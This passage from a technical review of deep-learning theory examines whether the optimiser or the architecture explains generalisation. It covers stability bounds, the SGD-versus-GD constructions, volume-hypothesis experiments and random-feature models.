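Whitening removes information from $K$, and how much depends on the number of examples $n$ and the input dimension $d$. If $n\le d$, $K$ becomes the identity matrix, so the inputs are orthogonal and have the same length. If the whitening is based on the training and test inputs together, a training step does not change the first layer's output for any test input, and the test predictions carry no information about the correct answers. More commonly, the whitening is based on the training inputs alone. Test inputs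 then still overlap with training inputs, and the network can interpolate between them, but its deeper layers learn nothing from how the training inputs relate to one another.

If $n>d$, some of the information survives whitening. Wadia and colleagues show that $nd-d(d-1)/2$ numbers are enough to describe everything in the original inputs that can affect the predictions (when $n$ is at least $d$), whereas $(n-d)d$ are enough after whitening. For large $d$, that is a third fewer when $n=2d$ but only about 5% fewer when $n=10d$. They therefore expect whitening to do little harm when examples far outnumber dimensions. But in their experiments on CIFAR-10, fully connected networks trained on whitened data were still 20% behind with an order of magnitude more examples than input dimensions. The lost information seems to matter more than its share of the total suggests.

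Very wide networks behave like linear models in their parameters. In second-order training of these networks, the relevant dimension $d$ is the number of parameters, so the condition $n\le d$ holds for every overparameterised network.

Linear regression shows why the loss matters. Under gradient descent with very small steps, the part of $w$ along the $i$-th eigenvector of the inputs' covariance matrix, with eigenvalue $\lambda_i$, covers a fraction $1-e^{-\lambda_i t}$ of the distance to its final value by training time $t$. The model therefore learns directions with large variance first. In many datasets these directions contain most of the signal and the others are mostly noise, so stopping early captures the signal and leaves out much of the noise. Whitening the inputs makes all the eigenvalues equal, so the model learns signal and noise at the same rate.

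This explanation helps reconcile the two papers because it concerns the path training takes. When examples outnumber dimensions, least squares has a single solution and whitening doesn't change its predictions. Amari and colleagues point out that otherwise, Newton's method based on the training data ends at the same minimum-norm solution as gradient descent. So in linear regression, whitening based on the training data does harm only if training stops early. In a nonlinear network, a different path can also lead to a different final solution.

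Wadia and colleagues also trained a small convolutional network on 10,240 CIFAR-10 images with the Gauss–Newton method, a close relative of Newton's method. The network reached its best validation loss in roughly a hundredth of the steps it took with gradient descent. Its training loss was lower than with gradient descent but its test loss was higher, as expected if optimisation and generalisation conflict.

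They then tried the preconditioner $((1-\lambda)B+\lambda I)^{-1}$, where $B$ is the Gauss–Newton curvature matrix. Setting $\lambda=0$ gives the pure method and $\lambda=1$ gives gradient descent. Every value of $\lambda$ below 1 needed fewer steps than gradient descent, and values around $0.5$ also gave a lower test loss. In this experiment, faster optimisation conflicted with generalisation only when $\lambda$ was near 0.

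Second-order information can also help with goals other than accuracy on one fixed task. Pascanu and colleagues trained small networks on three versions of a handwritten-digit task in turn, each with the pixels in a different order. Networks trained with Shampoo, an approximate second-order method, forgot less of the earlier versions than networks trained with SGD or AdamW (a variant of Adam). Their internal representations also had a lower effective rank, which the researchers think leaves more room for later tasks. They present the experiment mainly as an illustration of their argument.

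### Stability and the length of training

The results so far concern where training ends or which directions it learns first. Stability gives a bound on the generalisation gap that depends on how long training has run. Hardt, Recht and Singer (2015), in *Train faster, generalize better*, call a training algorithm $A$ $\epsilon$-uniformly stable if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(A(S);z)-\ell(A(S');z)\big]\le\epsilon$$

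for every example $z$ and every two training sets $S$ and $S'$ that differ in one example. Here $\ell(A(S);z)$ is the loss on $z$ of the model trained on $S$, and the average is over the algorithm's random choices.

The expected generalisation gap of such an algorithm is at most $\epsilon$. If we replace one training example with a fresh one and train again, the fresh example is new to the first model but part of the second model's training set. By stability, the two models' losses on it differ by at most $\epsilon$ on average, so the expected loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher on new examples than on training examples.

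For SGD on a convex loss, the bound follows from comparing two runs, one on $S$ and one on $S'$, that make the same random choices. Suppose the gradient is never longer than $M$, and the loss is $\beta$-smooth, meaning that its gradient changes by at most $\beta$ times the distance moved. At most steps, the two runs use the same example. A gradient step on a smooth convex loss can't push two points further apart if the step size is at most $2/\beta$. With probability $1/n$ the runs reach the example on which they differ, and the distance between them then grows by at most $2\eta_t M$, where $\eta_t$ is the step size. Adding this up over $T$ steps gives

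$$\epsilon\le\frac{2M^2}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\eta_t.$$

With a constant step size $\eta$, each pass over the data adds $2M^2\eta$ to the bound, however large the dataset is. If $M=1$ and $\eta=0.005$, each pass adds 0.01. The number of parameters does not appear in the bound.

If the loss also curves upwards by at least $\mu$ in every direction, for example because of a penalty on large weights, the bound is $2M^2/(\mu n)$ no matter how long training runs.

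Without convexity, even steps on the same example can move the two runs further apart. Hardt and colleagues therefore require step sizes to shrink at least as fast as $c/t$ for a constant $c$. The runs are unlikely to use the differing example early on, and by the time they do, the steps are small. The bound grows as $T^{\beta c/(\beta c+1)}/n$. If $\beta c=1$, training can last almost $n^2$ steps before the bound becomes useless, but if $\beta c=9$, it can last only about $n^{1.1}$ steps.

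Hardt and colleagues conclude that short training improves generalisation, and they suggest designing architectures that SGD can train quickly. Their bounds count the steps of a single algorithm and don't cover switching to one that makes more progress per step, so they don't rule out a conflict between faster optimisers and good generalisation.

### The trade-off between speed and stability

Chen, Jin and Yu (2018), in *Stability and Convergence Trade-off of Iterative Optimization Algorithms*, make that comparison. For an algorithm stopped after $T$ steps, let $\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$ be the amount by which its training loss exceeds the minimum, and let $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}$ be its uniform stability, both in the worst case over all $\beta$-smooth convex losses on a region of size $R$. They prove that

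$$\epsilon_{\text{stab}}(T)+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}(T)\ge\frac{R^2\beta}{C\sqrt n}$$

for some constant $C$. The first part of the proof is short. The expected loss of the trained model exceeds the best possible loss by at most $\epsilon_{\text{stab}}+\epsilon_{\text{opt}}$. No method of any kind can keep this excess below order $1/\sqrt n$ on every such problem, so the sum can't be smaller than that either. An algorithm that converges quickly must therefore lose stability quickly.

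Nesterov's accelerated gradient method, a form of momentum, is the standard example. Ignoring constants, gradient descent has an optimisation error of $1/T$ and a stability of $T/n$, while the accelerated method has $1/T^2$ and $T^2/n$. Both squares come from how far the accelerated method moves. On a loss with constant slope, gradient descent covers a distance proportional to $T$ in $T$ steps, while the accelerated method covers a distance proportional to $T^2$. Changing one of the $n$ examples changes the average slope by order $1/n$, and the effect of that change grows at the same rate as the distance.

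With $n=10{,}000$ the sums are:

| Steps | Gradient descent: $1/T+T/n$ | Accelerated: $1/T^2+T^2/n$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 + 0.001 = 0.101 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 |
| 30 | 0.033 + 0.003 = 0.036 | 0.001 + 0.09 = 0.091 |
| 100 | 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02 | 0.0001 + 1 = 1.0 |

Both methods have the same best total, 0.02, which gradient descent reaches after 100 steps and the accelerated method after 10. If both run for 100 steps, the accelerated method has a much worse guarantee, but only because it should have stopped much earlier. Its disadvantage is that its total is more sensitive to the stopping time. Gradient descent stays within twice its best total from step 27 to step 373, and the accelerated method only from step 6 to step 19. So the trade-off theorem does not imply that a faster optimiser generalises worse when each method stops at its own best time.

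Chen and colleagues proved the $T^2/n$ bound only for quadratic losses and conjectured that it holds for all smooth convex ones. Attia and Koren (2021) disproved the conjecture in *Algorithmic Instabilities of Accelerated Gradient Descent*. They built a one-dimensional convex function from stretches of constant slope and stretches of strong curvature, then followed two runs of the accelerated method from slightly different starting points. Where the slope is constant, the run with more momentum pulls ahead. When the curvature returns, the run behind meets a steeper gradient, gains more momentum and overtakes the other by a larger margin. The gap between the runs grows exponentially with the number of steps.

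In a simplified version of their calculation, with the momentum parameter fixed at 0.9, the gap grows by at least 15% per step on average. At that rate, a difference of one part in 10,000 would reach order one after about 66 steps. With the accelerated method, the stability guarantee can become useless after on the order of $\log n$ steps.

Ordinary momentum is much more stable. Hardt and colleagues had suggested that momentum might speed up training at the expense of generalisation. *Stochastic Gradient Descent with Momentum is Algorithmically Stable* (Lei, Wang and Yuan, 2026) examines this idea for SGD with a constant momentum parameter $m$ on smooth convex losses. It finds that momentum worsens the stability bound by at most a factor of order $1/(1-m)^{3/2}$, which is about 32 for the common choice $m=0.9$. This factor doesn't grow with the number of training examples $n$, and with suitable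 step sizes the excess loss on new data still falls as $1/\sqrt n$, the best possible rate.

This doesn't contradict Attia and Koren, because Lei and colleagues keep the momentum constant, whereas Nesterov's method raises it towards 1 during training. Lei and colleagues also measure stability on average over datasets, while Attia and Koren measure the worst case.

### Equal training error but different test error

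Stability bounds are upper limits on the generalisation gap, and the true gap could be much smaller. Showing that the choice of optimiser can cause bad generalisation requires a problem where it does. *SGD Generalizes Better Than GD (And Regularization Doesn't Help)* (Amir, Koren and Livni, 2021) constructs one with loss functions that are convex and have bounded slope but aren't smooth. The paper compares gradient descent on the full training set with single-pass SGD, which uses each example once.

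On every problem of this kind, SGD comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible expected loss after about $1/\varepsilon^2$ steps. In the same number of steps, full-batch gradient descent can bring the training loss within $\varepsilon$ of its minimum. On the problem that Amir and colleagues constructed, however, its expected loss stays above the best possible by a constant amount. With step size $\eta$, the excess is at least of order

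$$\min\Big\{\eta\sqrt T+\frac{1}{\eta T},\;1\Big\}.$$

The usual choice $\eta=1/\sqrt T$ makes the first term equal to 1. To reduce that term to $\varepsilon$, we need $\eta\le\varepsilon/\sqrt T$. The second term is then at least $1/(\varepsilon\sqrt T)$, which is at most $\varepsilon$ only if $T\ge1/\varepsilon^4$. For $\varepsilon=0.01$, ignoring constants, gradient descent takes 100 million steps and SGD takes 10,000.

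One of the construction's two ingredients is a loss with far more than $2^n$ coordinates, where $n$ is the number of training examples. Each example penalises each coordinate with probability one half, so by chance some coordinates go unpenalised in all $n$ examples. Moving along such a coordinate does not change the training loss but increases the expected loss on new data.

The other component is a function on which full-batch gradient descent is unstable. It includes the maximum over all coordinates, so each step changes whichever coordinate is largest, and a tiny difference in the data can set off a long series of changes. Amir and colleagues combined the two components so that this instability moves gradient descent into the harmful coordinates.

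Penalising large weights doesn't solve the problem. In theory the penalty ensures that the exact minimum generalises well, but to guarantee a test error of $\varepsilon$, gradient descent would have to bring the penalised training loss within about $\varepsilon^2$ of its minimum, which again takes about $1/\varepsilon^4$ steps.

Later work suggests that SGD's success comes from seeing fresh examples rather than from its noise. In a single pass, each gradient is an unbiased estimate of the gradient of the expected loss, so SGD in effect minimises the expected loss directly. This no longer holds once examples repeat. In *Flat Minima and Generalization*, Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026) cite proofs that SGD with several passes can also fail on non-smooth convex problems, and note that both gradient descent and SGD generalise optimally when the convex loss is smooth. This advantage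 of SGD over full-batch training therefore depends on both fresh data and a non-smooth loss.

### Worst-case theory and real networks

Neither the failures nor the guarantees apply directly to neural networks, because their losses aren't convex and ReLU networks have kinks. The construction of Amir and colleagues is also extremely large. It uses at least $2^{n+5}$ parameters for every step of training, which is more than $10^{31}$ per step for 100 examples.

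A more basic problem with uniform stability is that it is defined over every possible dataset, including those with random labels. In the random-label experiment, the small Inception network had a generalisation gap of 90 percentage points, so any valid uniform-stability bound for a training run of that length must be at least 0.9. Such a bound can't explain why the gap is so much smaller when the labels are real.

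An algorithm can also generalise without being stable. Amir and colleagues point out that single-pass SGD is unstable on an earlier example where full-batch gradient descent is also unstable, yet SGD is guaranteed not to overfit. Katende (2026), in *A Function-Space Stability Boundary for Generalization in Interpolating Learning Systems*, makes a similar argument about benign overfitting in linear models, but only sketches the proof. Replacing one training example can greatly change such a model's predictions at certain inputs. These changes lie in directions that barely affect the average error, so the model still predicts well, but a worst-case stability bound for it can't be small.

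Katende proposes measuring sensitivity along the path of a particular training run, by tracking how far the predictions drift when one example changes. In Katende's experiments, this measure predicted differences in generalisation between optimisers and between step sizes.

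## The view that the network's structure matters more than the optimiser

Removing the optimiser can show how much it contributes. Guess and check does this by repeatedly drawing all of a network's parameters at random until the network fits every training example. The chance of finding a solution this way depends only on how much of the parameter space it occupies. In *Loss Landscapes are All You Need* (2023), Chiang, Ni and colleagues used this procedure to argue for the volume hypothesis, which holds that most of the space of parameter settings that fit the training data is filled by settings that generalise well.

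Huang and colleagues suggested in *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* (2020) that solutions that generalise badly might take up less of the parameter space than those that generalise well. They trained the same image network with eleven gradient methods and two methods that don't use gradients, and all thirteen generalised far better than a linear model. The methods' results still differed, so the experiment left open how much the choice of optimiser matters.

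### Why random weights favour simple functions

When every parameter setting is equally likely, some functions are more likely than others because more settings compute them. Buzaglo, Harel and colleagues (2024) turned this observation into a theorem in *How Uniform Random Weights Induce Non-uniform Bias*. They assume that a small "teacher" network generates the correct labels and every weight takes one of $Q$ values, including zero, as in a computer's number format.

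The argument is easiest to follow with one hidden layer and no biases. Let the input have $d_0$ coordinates, the teacher $k$ hidden neurons and the large network $K$. The large network computes exactly the teacher's function if $k$ of its neurons copy the teacher's and the other $K-k$ have output weights of zero. The incoming weights of those other neurons can then take any value, because nothing they compute reaches the output. Only the $d_0k$ incoming weights of the copies and the $K$ output weights have to take particular values, so a random draw reproduces the teacher with probability

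$$p\ge Q^{-(d_0k+K)}.$$

Copying a teacher with 100 inputs and 5 neurons into a network of 1,000 neurons restricts 1,500 of the larger network's 101,000 weights. If each weight can take $Q=4$ values, the remaining 99,500 weights can be set in $4^{99{,}500}$ ways, so at least that many settings of the larger network reproduce the teacher.

Guess and check would draw a copy of the teacher after about $1/p$ attempts on average, and it would stop there at the latest, because the copy fits any training set. In effect it chooses from a list of about $1/p$ networks that was complete before anyone saw the data. A network that errs on more than a fraction $\varepsilon$ of new inputs fits all $n$ training examples with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n\le e^{-\varepsilon n}$. The expected number of bad networks on the list that survive the check is therefore at most about $e^{-\varepsilon n}/p$,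 which is tiny once $n$ is well above $\log(1/p)/\varepsilon$. Buzaglo and colleagues prove that the error stays below $\varepsilon$ with probability at least $1-\delta$ if

$$n>\frac{\log(1/p)+3\log(2/\delta)}{\varepsilon}.$$

For the example above, with $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.01$, about 21,000 examples are enough, far fewer than the network has weights. A bound that counted all the weights of the large network would require 1.4 million examples.

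This explains why a learner would arrive at a compressible model, which Wilson's appeal to such models did not. Random drawing picks each function in proportion to the number of parameter settings that compute it, and functions that a small network can compute have the most settings. However, this explanation is for guess and check, and gradient descent does not draw at random. The explanation also depends on many settings computing the same function. If every function had exactly one setting, guess and check would need as many examples as the full size of the large network suggests.

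In deeper networks, the reduction in required examples is smaller, because switching off a spare neuron means setting its connections to every copied neuron in the next layer to zero. Many practical networks have a separate scaling factor for each neuron, which removes the need for most of these zeros because setting that one factor to zero switches the neuron off. The required number of examples then grows with the size of the teacher plus a term proportional to the number of neurons in the large network.

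Nobody knows how small a teacher could be for a real task. Buzaglo and colleagues calculated how small it would have to be for their bound to match the test errors of two standard image networks on ImageNet. To match ResNet18's error of roughly 30%, the teacher would need to have an eighth as many channels per layer and about 241,000 parameters. To match ResNet50's error of 25%, it would need to have about 159,000 parameters. They could not check whether such teachers exist, and the theorem requires a perfect one. They also prove a version for teachers that make some errors, but the number of examples then grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$ instead of $1/\varepsilon$.

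### Continuous weights and wrong labels

The counting argument fails for real-valued weights because the settings that exactly reproduce a teacher network have zero volume, just as a line has zero area. Buzaglo and colleagues addressed this problem only for two-layer networks and with an extra assumption about margins. Madhow and Wang cover ReLU networks of any depth by measuring the volume of approximate copies, which they call deep lifts.

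Suppose the small network has $w$ neurons in each of $d$ layers, the large one has $W$ neurons in each of $D$ layers, and every weight lies between $-M$ and $M$. In each layer of the large network, $w$ neurons reproduce the small network, and the weights between them may vary within narrow intervals around the small network's values. The other $W-w$ neurons have strongly negative biases and only weak connections from the first $w$. Their inputs therefore stay below zero, so the ReLU sets their outputs to zero and their outgoing weights can take any value. This construction restricts about $wW$ of the $W^2$ weights in each layer, or about $wWD$ in the whole network.

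If each restricted weight has to fall within a fraction $1/q$ of its range, the approximate copies fill at least about $q^{-wWD}$ of the parameter space. All of them fit the training data. Settings that fit the data but err on more than a fraction $t$ of new inputs fill at most $e^{-tn}$ of the space on average, where $n$ is the number of training examples. So, up to constants in the exponent, the bad settings make up at most

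$$q^{\,wWD}\,e^{-tn}$$

of those that fit. This becomes small when $t$ exceeds $wWD\log q/n$. A small change to an early weight can grow exponentially as it passes through the $d$ layers of the small network, so the intervals may have to shrink exponentially with $d$, and $\log q$ then contributes a factor of $d$. The resulting error rate is of order

$$\frac{wdWD}{n}$$

up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the numbers of inputs and outputs. Here "error" means the probability that a prediction on a new input misses the correct value by more than a set tolerance $\tau$.

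The theorem assumes that the labels contain no noise and that the small network comes within $\tau/2$ of the true function on every possible input. The large network must be wider than the small one and at least as deep. The bound holds for the smallest network that qualifies, even if nobody knows which network that is. With $w=5$, $d=2$, $W=1{,}000$ and $D=10$, the product $wdWD$ is 100,000, while the large network has about 9 million parameters. But the rate grows in proportion to $W$, so the theorem can explain why extra width does limited harm, but not why it would help.

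Madhow and Wang also let an adversary change up to $m$ of the $n$ labels by a bounded amount after seeing the inputs. The random network has to fit the wrong labels along with the right ones, and its error against the true function is then of order

$$\frac{W(wD+m)d}{n}.$$

Their proof adds a narrow spike to the small network at each corrupted input, much as Lin and colleagues did to build a good interpolating solution. The large network must have room for about $m/D$ spikes per layer, and the allowed weights must be large enough to make the spikes steep. The proof uses the spikes to measure volume, and the random network does not need to contain them.

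If a constant fraction $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong, the bound levels off at order $W\varepsilon$ over a wide range of training-set sizes, which resembles tempered overfitting. The bound is weak for wide networks. With 1,000 neurons per layer, and ignoring constants, it is informative only if fewer than one label in a thousand is wrong.

### Tests with at most 32 examples

These theorems don't compare guess and check with gradient descent, and direct comparisons are hard to run because a random function labels $n$ two-class examples correctly with probability $2^{-n}$. That is one in 65,536 for 16 examples and about one in four billion for 32. Chiang and colleagues therefore used very small training sets. They found that guess and check and another gradient-free method reached test accuracy comparable to that of SGD.

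Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, traced this finding to how Chiang and colleagues had initialised SGD. They had drawn the starting weights uniformly from the range $-1$ to $1$, which makes the network's outputs very large. Once such a network labels every example correctly, its loss and gradients are almost zero, so SGD stops while some examples are still close to the boundary between the classes. With 16 images of the digits 0 and 7, SGD with these starting weights averaged 83.6% test accuracy and guess and check 82.8%. With the smaller starting weights that practitioners normally use, SGD reached 96.3%. The accuracy of guess and check did not change, because rescaling a layer of a ReLU network without biases leaves its classifications the same.

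Peleg and Hein also objected to how Chiang and colleagues compared networks of different sizes. Once a network classifies every example correctly, scaling up its weights lowers the loss without changing any decision, so losses must be normalised before they are compared. Chiang and colleagues divided the outputs by the product of the sizes of the weight matrices. Among networks with similar normalised loss, wider ones did better under guess and check. When Peleg and Hein instead divided by an estimate of how steeply the output changes with the input, the trend reversed. They based their conclusions on plain test accuracy, which needs no such normalisation.

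By that measure, wider networks did better under SGD but about the same under guess and check, and the share of random networks that fitted the data did not change. Deeper networks were less accurate under guess and check, and either worse or no different under SGD. Peleg and Hein conclude that the benefit of width comes from SGD, while the harm from depth with these tiny training sets comes from the architecture.

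Two further results challenge the volume hypothesis. Peleg and Hein used guess and check to find networks that fitted the training data, then trained these networks with SGD. Test accuracy rose in almost every case, so typical solutions were worse than those SGD tends to find. They also trained their narrowest network on 400 examples, and it fitted them all and generalised well. Good settings therefore existed in the narrow network, but SGD did not find them from a handful of examples. This also bears on the size conflict, since Peleg and Hein ask whether large networks are necessary or whether a better optimiser could get the same results from small ones.

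All of this concerns two-class problems with at most 32 training examples. The theorems of the previous sections give no guarantee for so little data, because even a small teacher has more than 32 weights.

### Larger training sets

Randomly drawn parameter settings rarely fit larger training sets, so researchers have to estimate volumes another way. The Wang–Landau algorithm, from physics, estimates how many states of a system have each energy. Zhang (2022), in *Correlation between entropy and generalizability in a neural network*, applied it to a small network that learned to separate points on a spiral. Among settings with no training errors, those that took up the most volume had very high test accuracy, and the accuracy rose with depth.

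Yang and colleagues (2026) applied a related technique from molecular dynamics to a range of models and larger training sets. According to *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, they found that in many of these models, most of the parameter volume with low training loss had test performance similar to or better than that of carefully optimised SGD. They called this the high-entropy advantage, where entropy is the logarithm of the volume. In one of their examples, the advantage disappeared once the network was wide enough.

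*The Grokked Illusion* (2026) compares networks sampled from the high-volume region with networks trained by AdamW, on arithmetic with remainders. Both kinds of network then had to memorise new, noisy data. The sampled networks kept about 95% test accuracy on the original task, while the AdamW networks dropped to about 75%. The sampled networks also had a higher effective rank. Dragutinović et al. and Pascanu et al. had associated better solutions with a lower effective rank, so it is not a reliable sign of a good solution.

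Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, who wrote *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, suspected that the amount of data explained why Peleg and Hein disagreed with Yang and colleagues. They used networks whose weights are all $+1$ or $-1$, so that volume becomes a count. Let $g(A,Q)$ be the number of weight settings with training accuracy $A$ and test accuracy $Q$ (here $Q$ is no longer a number of weight values). The Wang–Landau algorithm estimates it by a random walk:

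1. Flip a few randomly chosen weights, typically between three and nine, and measure the new accuracies $A'$ and $Q'$.
2. Accept the change with probability $\min(1,\;g(A,Q)/g(A',Q'))$, using the current estimate of $g$.
3. Multiply the estimate for the current pair of accuracies by a factor greater than 1, which makes the walk less likely to return there.
4. When the walk has visited all pairs about equally often, reduce the factor and continue.

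If $g$ were exact, the walk would spend equal time at every pair of accuracies, however rare. Pakman and colleagues then looked only at settings with no training errors and found the test accuracy at which $g$ is largest. Guess and check would almost always find a test accuracy near that value, because $g$ falls steeply on both sides of it.

The base network had 75,958 weights. One variant had an extra layer, and another had twice as many neurons in its hidden layer. The tasks were MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing), which each have ten classes. For comparison, the researchers trained the same binary networks with gradients and the Adam optimiser, using either the full training set or a mini-batch at each step. The table gives test accuracy in per cent, in the order random solution / full batch / mini-batch.

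| Task and network | 30 examples | 300 examples | 600 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, base | 28.5 / 58.7 / 55.9 | 66.6 / 83.2 / 78.3 | 75.0 / 88.5 / 81.7 |
| MNIST, deeper | 29.5 / 55.2 / 46.2 | 70.5 / 78.8 / 77.0 | 72.9 / 85.5 / 80.0 |
| MNIST, wider | 30.9 / 59.5 / 58.0 | 68.7 / 84.1 / 83.6 | 77.1 / 89.0 / 87.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST, base | 31.7 / 58.8 / 56.3 | 62.1 / 76.5 / 69.4 | 67.3 / 76.4 / 75.7 |
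| Fashion-MNIST, deeper | 32.4 / 53.6 / 49.9 | 61.5 / 72.8 / 67.6 | 65.6 / 71.0 / 72.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST, wider | 33.4 / 61.2 / 59.0 | 62.0 / 77.5 / 76.9 | 68.1 / 79.6 / 79.8 |

For the base network on MNIST, full-batch training's lead fell from about 30 percentage points with 30 examples to 13.5 with 600. The solutions also became more alike as the data grew, with test accuracies clustered more closely around the peak. Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimiser's bias matters most when data is scarce, and that the architecture becomes the main influence as data accumulates.

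Their figures support the first half of that conclusion better than the second. Gradient training did better in every comparison, and its lead shrank mostly between 30 and 300 examples. From 300 to 600, the lead of mini-batch training grew slightly in three of the six cases. In relative terms, the gap widened on MNIST, where random solutions of the base network made 1.7 times as many errors as full-batch training at 30 examples and 2.2 times as many at 600. On Fashion-MNIST the ratio fell from 1.7 to 1.4.

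Increasing width slightly improved the random solutions in five of the six comparisons, whereas Peleg and Hein had found no benefit, and increasing depth had mixed effects. Pakman and colleagues attribute these differences to the particular networks and datasets.

### Width and depth in matrix factorisation

Alexander and colleagues (2025) studied how width and depth affect generalisation in matrix factorisation, a simplified setting. The network's layers multiply together into one matrix, with or without nonlinear functions in between, and the training data gives only partial information about a target matrix. They proved that guess and check generalises worse as the layers become wider, and that gradient descent can do better in this setting. They also proved that guess and check improves as the network becomes deeper. Madhow and Wang cite this work as a limit on purely architectural explanations.

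A 2×2 matrix shows why width hurts. Suppose the target has rank one, meaning that its rows are multiples of each other, and we know every entry except $a_{22}$. Then $a_{11}a_{22}=a_{12}a_{21}$, which determines the missing entry. Take random matrices from a two-layer linear network with $k$ neurons in the middle and independent standard normal weights. The correlation between the products $a_{11}a_{22}$ and $a_{12}a_{21}$ is $1/k$. With $k=1$, every random matrix has rank one, so a draw that fits the three known entries also gets the fourth right. As $k$ grows, the entries approach independence, so fitting three of them gives less and less information about the fourth.

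Depth has the opposite effect. A product of many random matrices stretches one direction much more than the others, so it is close to rank one. For two-by-two matrices with standard normal entries, each extra factor halves the ratio of the smaller singular value to the larger, on average over a long product. A deep random network therefore favours matrices close to rank one even without an optimiser, which helps only because the target also has rank one.

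The experiments on ordinary networks don't follow this pattern. In Peleg and Hein's tests, increasing width left random solutions unchanged or slightly better, and increasing depth made them worse. Matrix factorisation does show that, even on the same task, architecture can be enough for good generalisation in one case, while good generalisation requires gradient descent in another.

### The volume around trained networks

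Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, estimate the volume of the region of parameter space around a trained network where the outputs stay almost the same. They move away from the trained parameters in random directions and measure how far they can go before the outputs change by more than a small threshold. For a network with $N$ parameters, the volume of this region is proportional to the average of $r^N$ over those directions, where $r$ is the distance to the region's edge.

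The large exponent makes the volume very difficult to estimate. With 31 million parameters, a direction only 1% longer than another counts about $10^{134{,}000}$ times as much, so nearly all the volume lies in long directions that random sampling almost never hits. Scherlis and Belrose reduce this problem by sampling flat directions more often. For large networks, they find these directions using the gradient statistics that Adam already collects. They estimate the probability that a random draw from the starting distribution would behave like the trained Pythia 31M, a small language model, at about one in $10^{360{,}000{,}000}$. They don't know how close this is to the true value, since their method tends to underestimate.

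Such tiny volumes don't refute the volume hypothesis, which concerns the relative sizes of good and bad regions. To compare these, Scherlis and Belrose trained one image network on CIFAR-10 normally and "poisoned" another by also rewarding it for wrong answers on a separate set of images. The poisoned network fitted its ordinary training data but generalised badly, and at the end of training its estimated volume was smaller, as the hypothesis predicts. Earlier in training its volume had often been larger, and it fell below that of the normal network at about the time overfitting set in. (Local volume is closely related to flatness, and some sharp minima generalise well too.)

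Scherlis and Belrose consider it more plausible that training reaches each low-loss region with a probability proportional to the region's total volume than that it samples parameter settings strictly in proportion to volume. They also suggest how the volume hypothesis could be true even if faster optimisers generalise worse. Simple functions have an advantage because they take up so much of the parameter space. Adaptive optimisers such as Adam behave somewhat like natural gradient descent, which measures its steps by how much the function changes, and this partly reduces the advantage. On this account, a faster optimiser could generalise worse because it relies less on the architecture's bias towards simple functions. They offer no experiment to test this.

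### What would decide the matter for ordinary networks

To test this view properly, the comparison by Pakman and colleagues would have to cover networks with continuous weights and training sets of ordinary size, and include a well-tuned optimiser. Their method is far too slow for that, because it measures accuracy on the full training and test sets at every step. The longest run, with 152,000 binary weights and 600 examples, took 645 hours. If typical solutions matched the test accuracy of SGD at 50,000 examples across several architectures, the optimiser's bias would be unnecessary for good generalisation on those tasks. A clear gap would mean that the architecture could explain only part of that generalisation.

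Even if accuracy were equal, gradient descent might reach equally good solutions for some reason other than their volume. Scherlis and Belrose propose a more direct test that measures the share of starting points from which training leads to a given behaviour. Researchers could then compare that share with the behaviour's share of the volume of all solutions that fit the data. Rough agreement would favour the architecture as the explanation, while a strong tendency for training to reach solutions with little volume would favour the optimiser. Researchers could also repeat Peleg and Hein's test on much larger training sets, starting SGD from typical solutions to see whether test accuracy still rises.

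Any of these tests would have to cover a range of tasks. Pakman and colleagues point out that whether a solution generalises well depends on the function it is supposed to learn, so the training set alone doesn't determine which regions of parameter space are good. They regard volume as a consequence of simplicity bias, the tendency of random weights to produce simple functions far more often than complex ones. The volume hypothesis could therefore hold for a network on tasks with a simple rule but fail for the same network on tasks without one.

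## The proposal to fix the features and solve a linear problem

Guess and check draws all of a network's weights at random. A much older approach draws only the inner weights at random and fits the output weights to the data. Each neuron in the last hidden layer then computes a fixed function of the input, called a feature, and the network's output is a weighted sum of these features. With squared loss, finding the best output weights is linear regression, which has no bad local minima. Wang and colleagues want to end the size conflict by choosing fixed features good enough that the inner weights don't need training.

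### Random features

Some of the earliest neural networks had randomly connected bottom layers. Rahimi and Recht (2008), in *Weighted Sums of Random Kitchen Sinks*, returned to the idea because drawing weights at random takes far less computing than optimising them. Their model is

$$f(x)=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\alpha_k\,\varphi(x;w_k),$$

where $\varphi$ is a simple function with values between $-1$ and $1$, and $w_k$ holds the inner weights of the $k$-th feature. The method draws $w_1,\dots,w_K$ independently from a distribution $p$ chosen in advance. It then finds the output weights $\alpha_k$ with the lowest training loss, subject to $|\alpha_k|\le C/K$ for some constant $C$. If the loss is convex, so is this problem.

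Their guarantee compares the result with functions that combine all possible features,

$$f^*(x)=\int\alpha(w)\,\varphi(x;w)\,dw,\qquad |\alpha(w)|\le C\,p(w).$$

Let $|D|$ be the number of training examples, since $n$ will soon stand for something else. With high probability, the expected loss exceeds that of the best such function by at most the order of

$$C\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{|D|}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt K}\right).$$

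The second term is the approximation error. If each randomly drawn feature had the weight $\alpha(w_k)/(Kp(w_k))$, the weighted sum would equal $f^*(x)$ on average over the draws. Each of its $K$ terms has size at most $C/K$, so the sum typically differs from $f^*$ by about $C/\sqrt K$. These weights are unknown in practice, but the weights the method fits do at least as well on the training data.

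The first term, the estimation error, doesn't contain $K$ because the limit on the output weights controls the model's capacity however many features there are. With 10,000 examples and $C=1$, increasing the number of features from 100 to 10,000 cuts the bound from 0.11 to 0.02, but a further increase to a million cuts the bound only to 0.011.

The bound guarantees little when the target depends mainly on features that $p$ rarely produces, because $C$ then has to be large. In *On the Approximation Power of Two-Layer Networks of Random ReLUs*, Hsu, Sanford and colleagues give nearly matching upper and lower bounds on how well random ReLU features can represent a smooth function. The bounds depend on how steep the function is, how many inputs it has and how much accuracy is needed.

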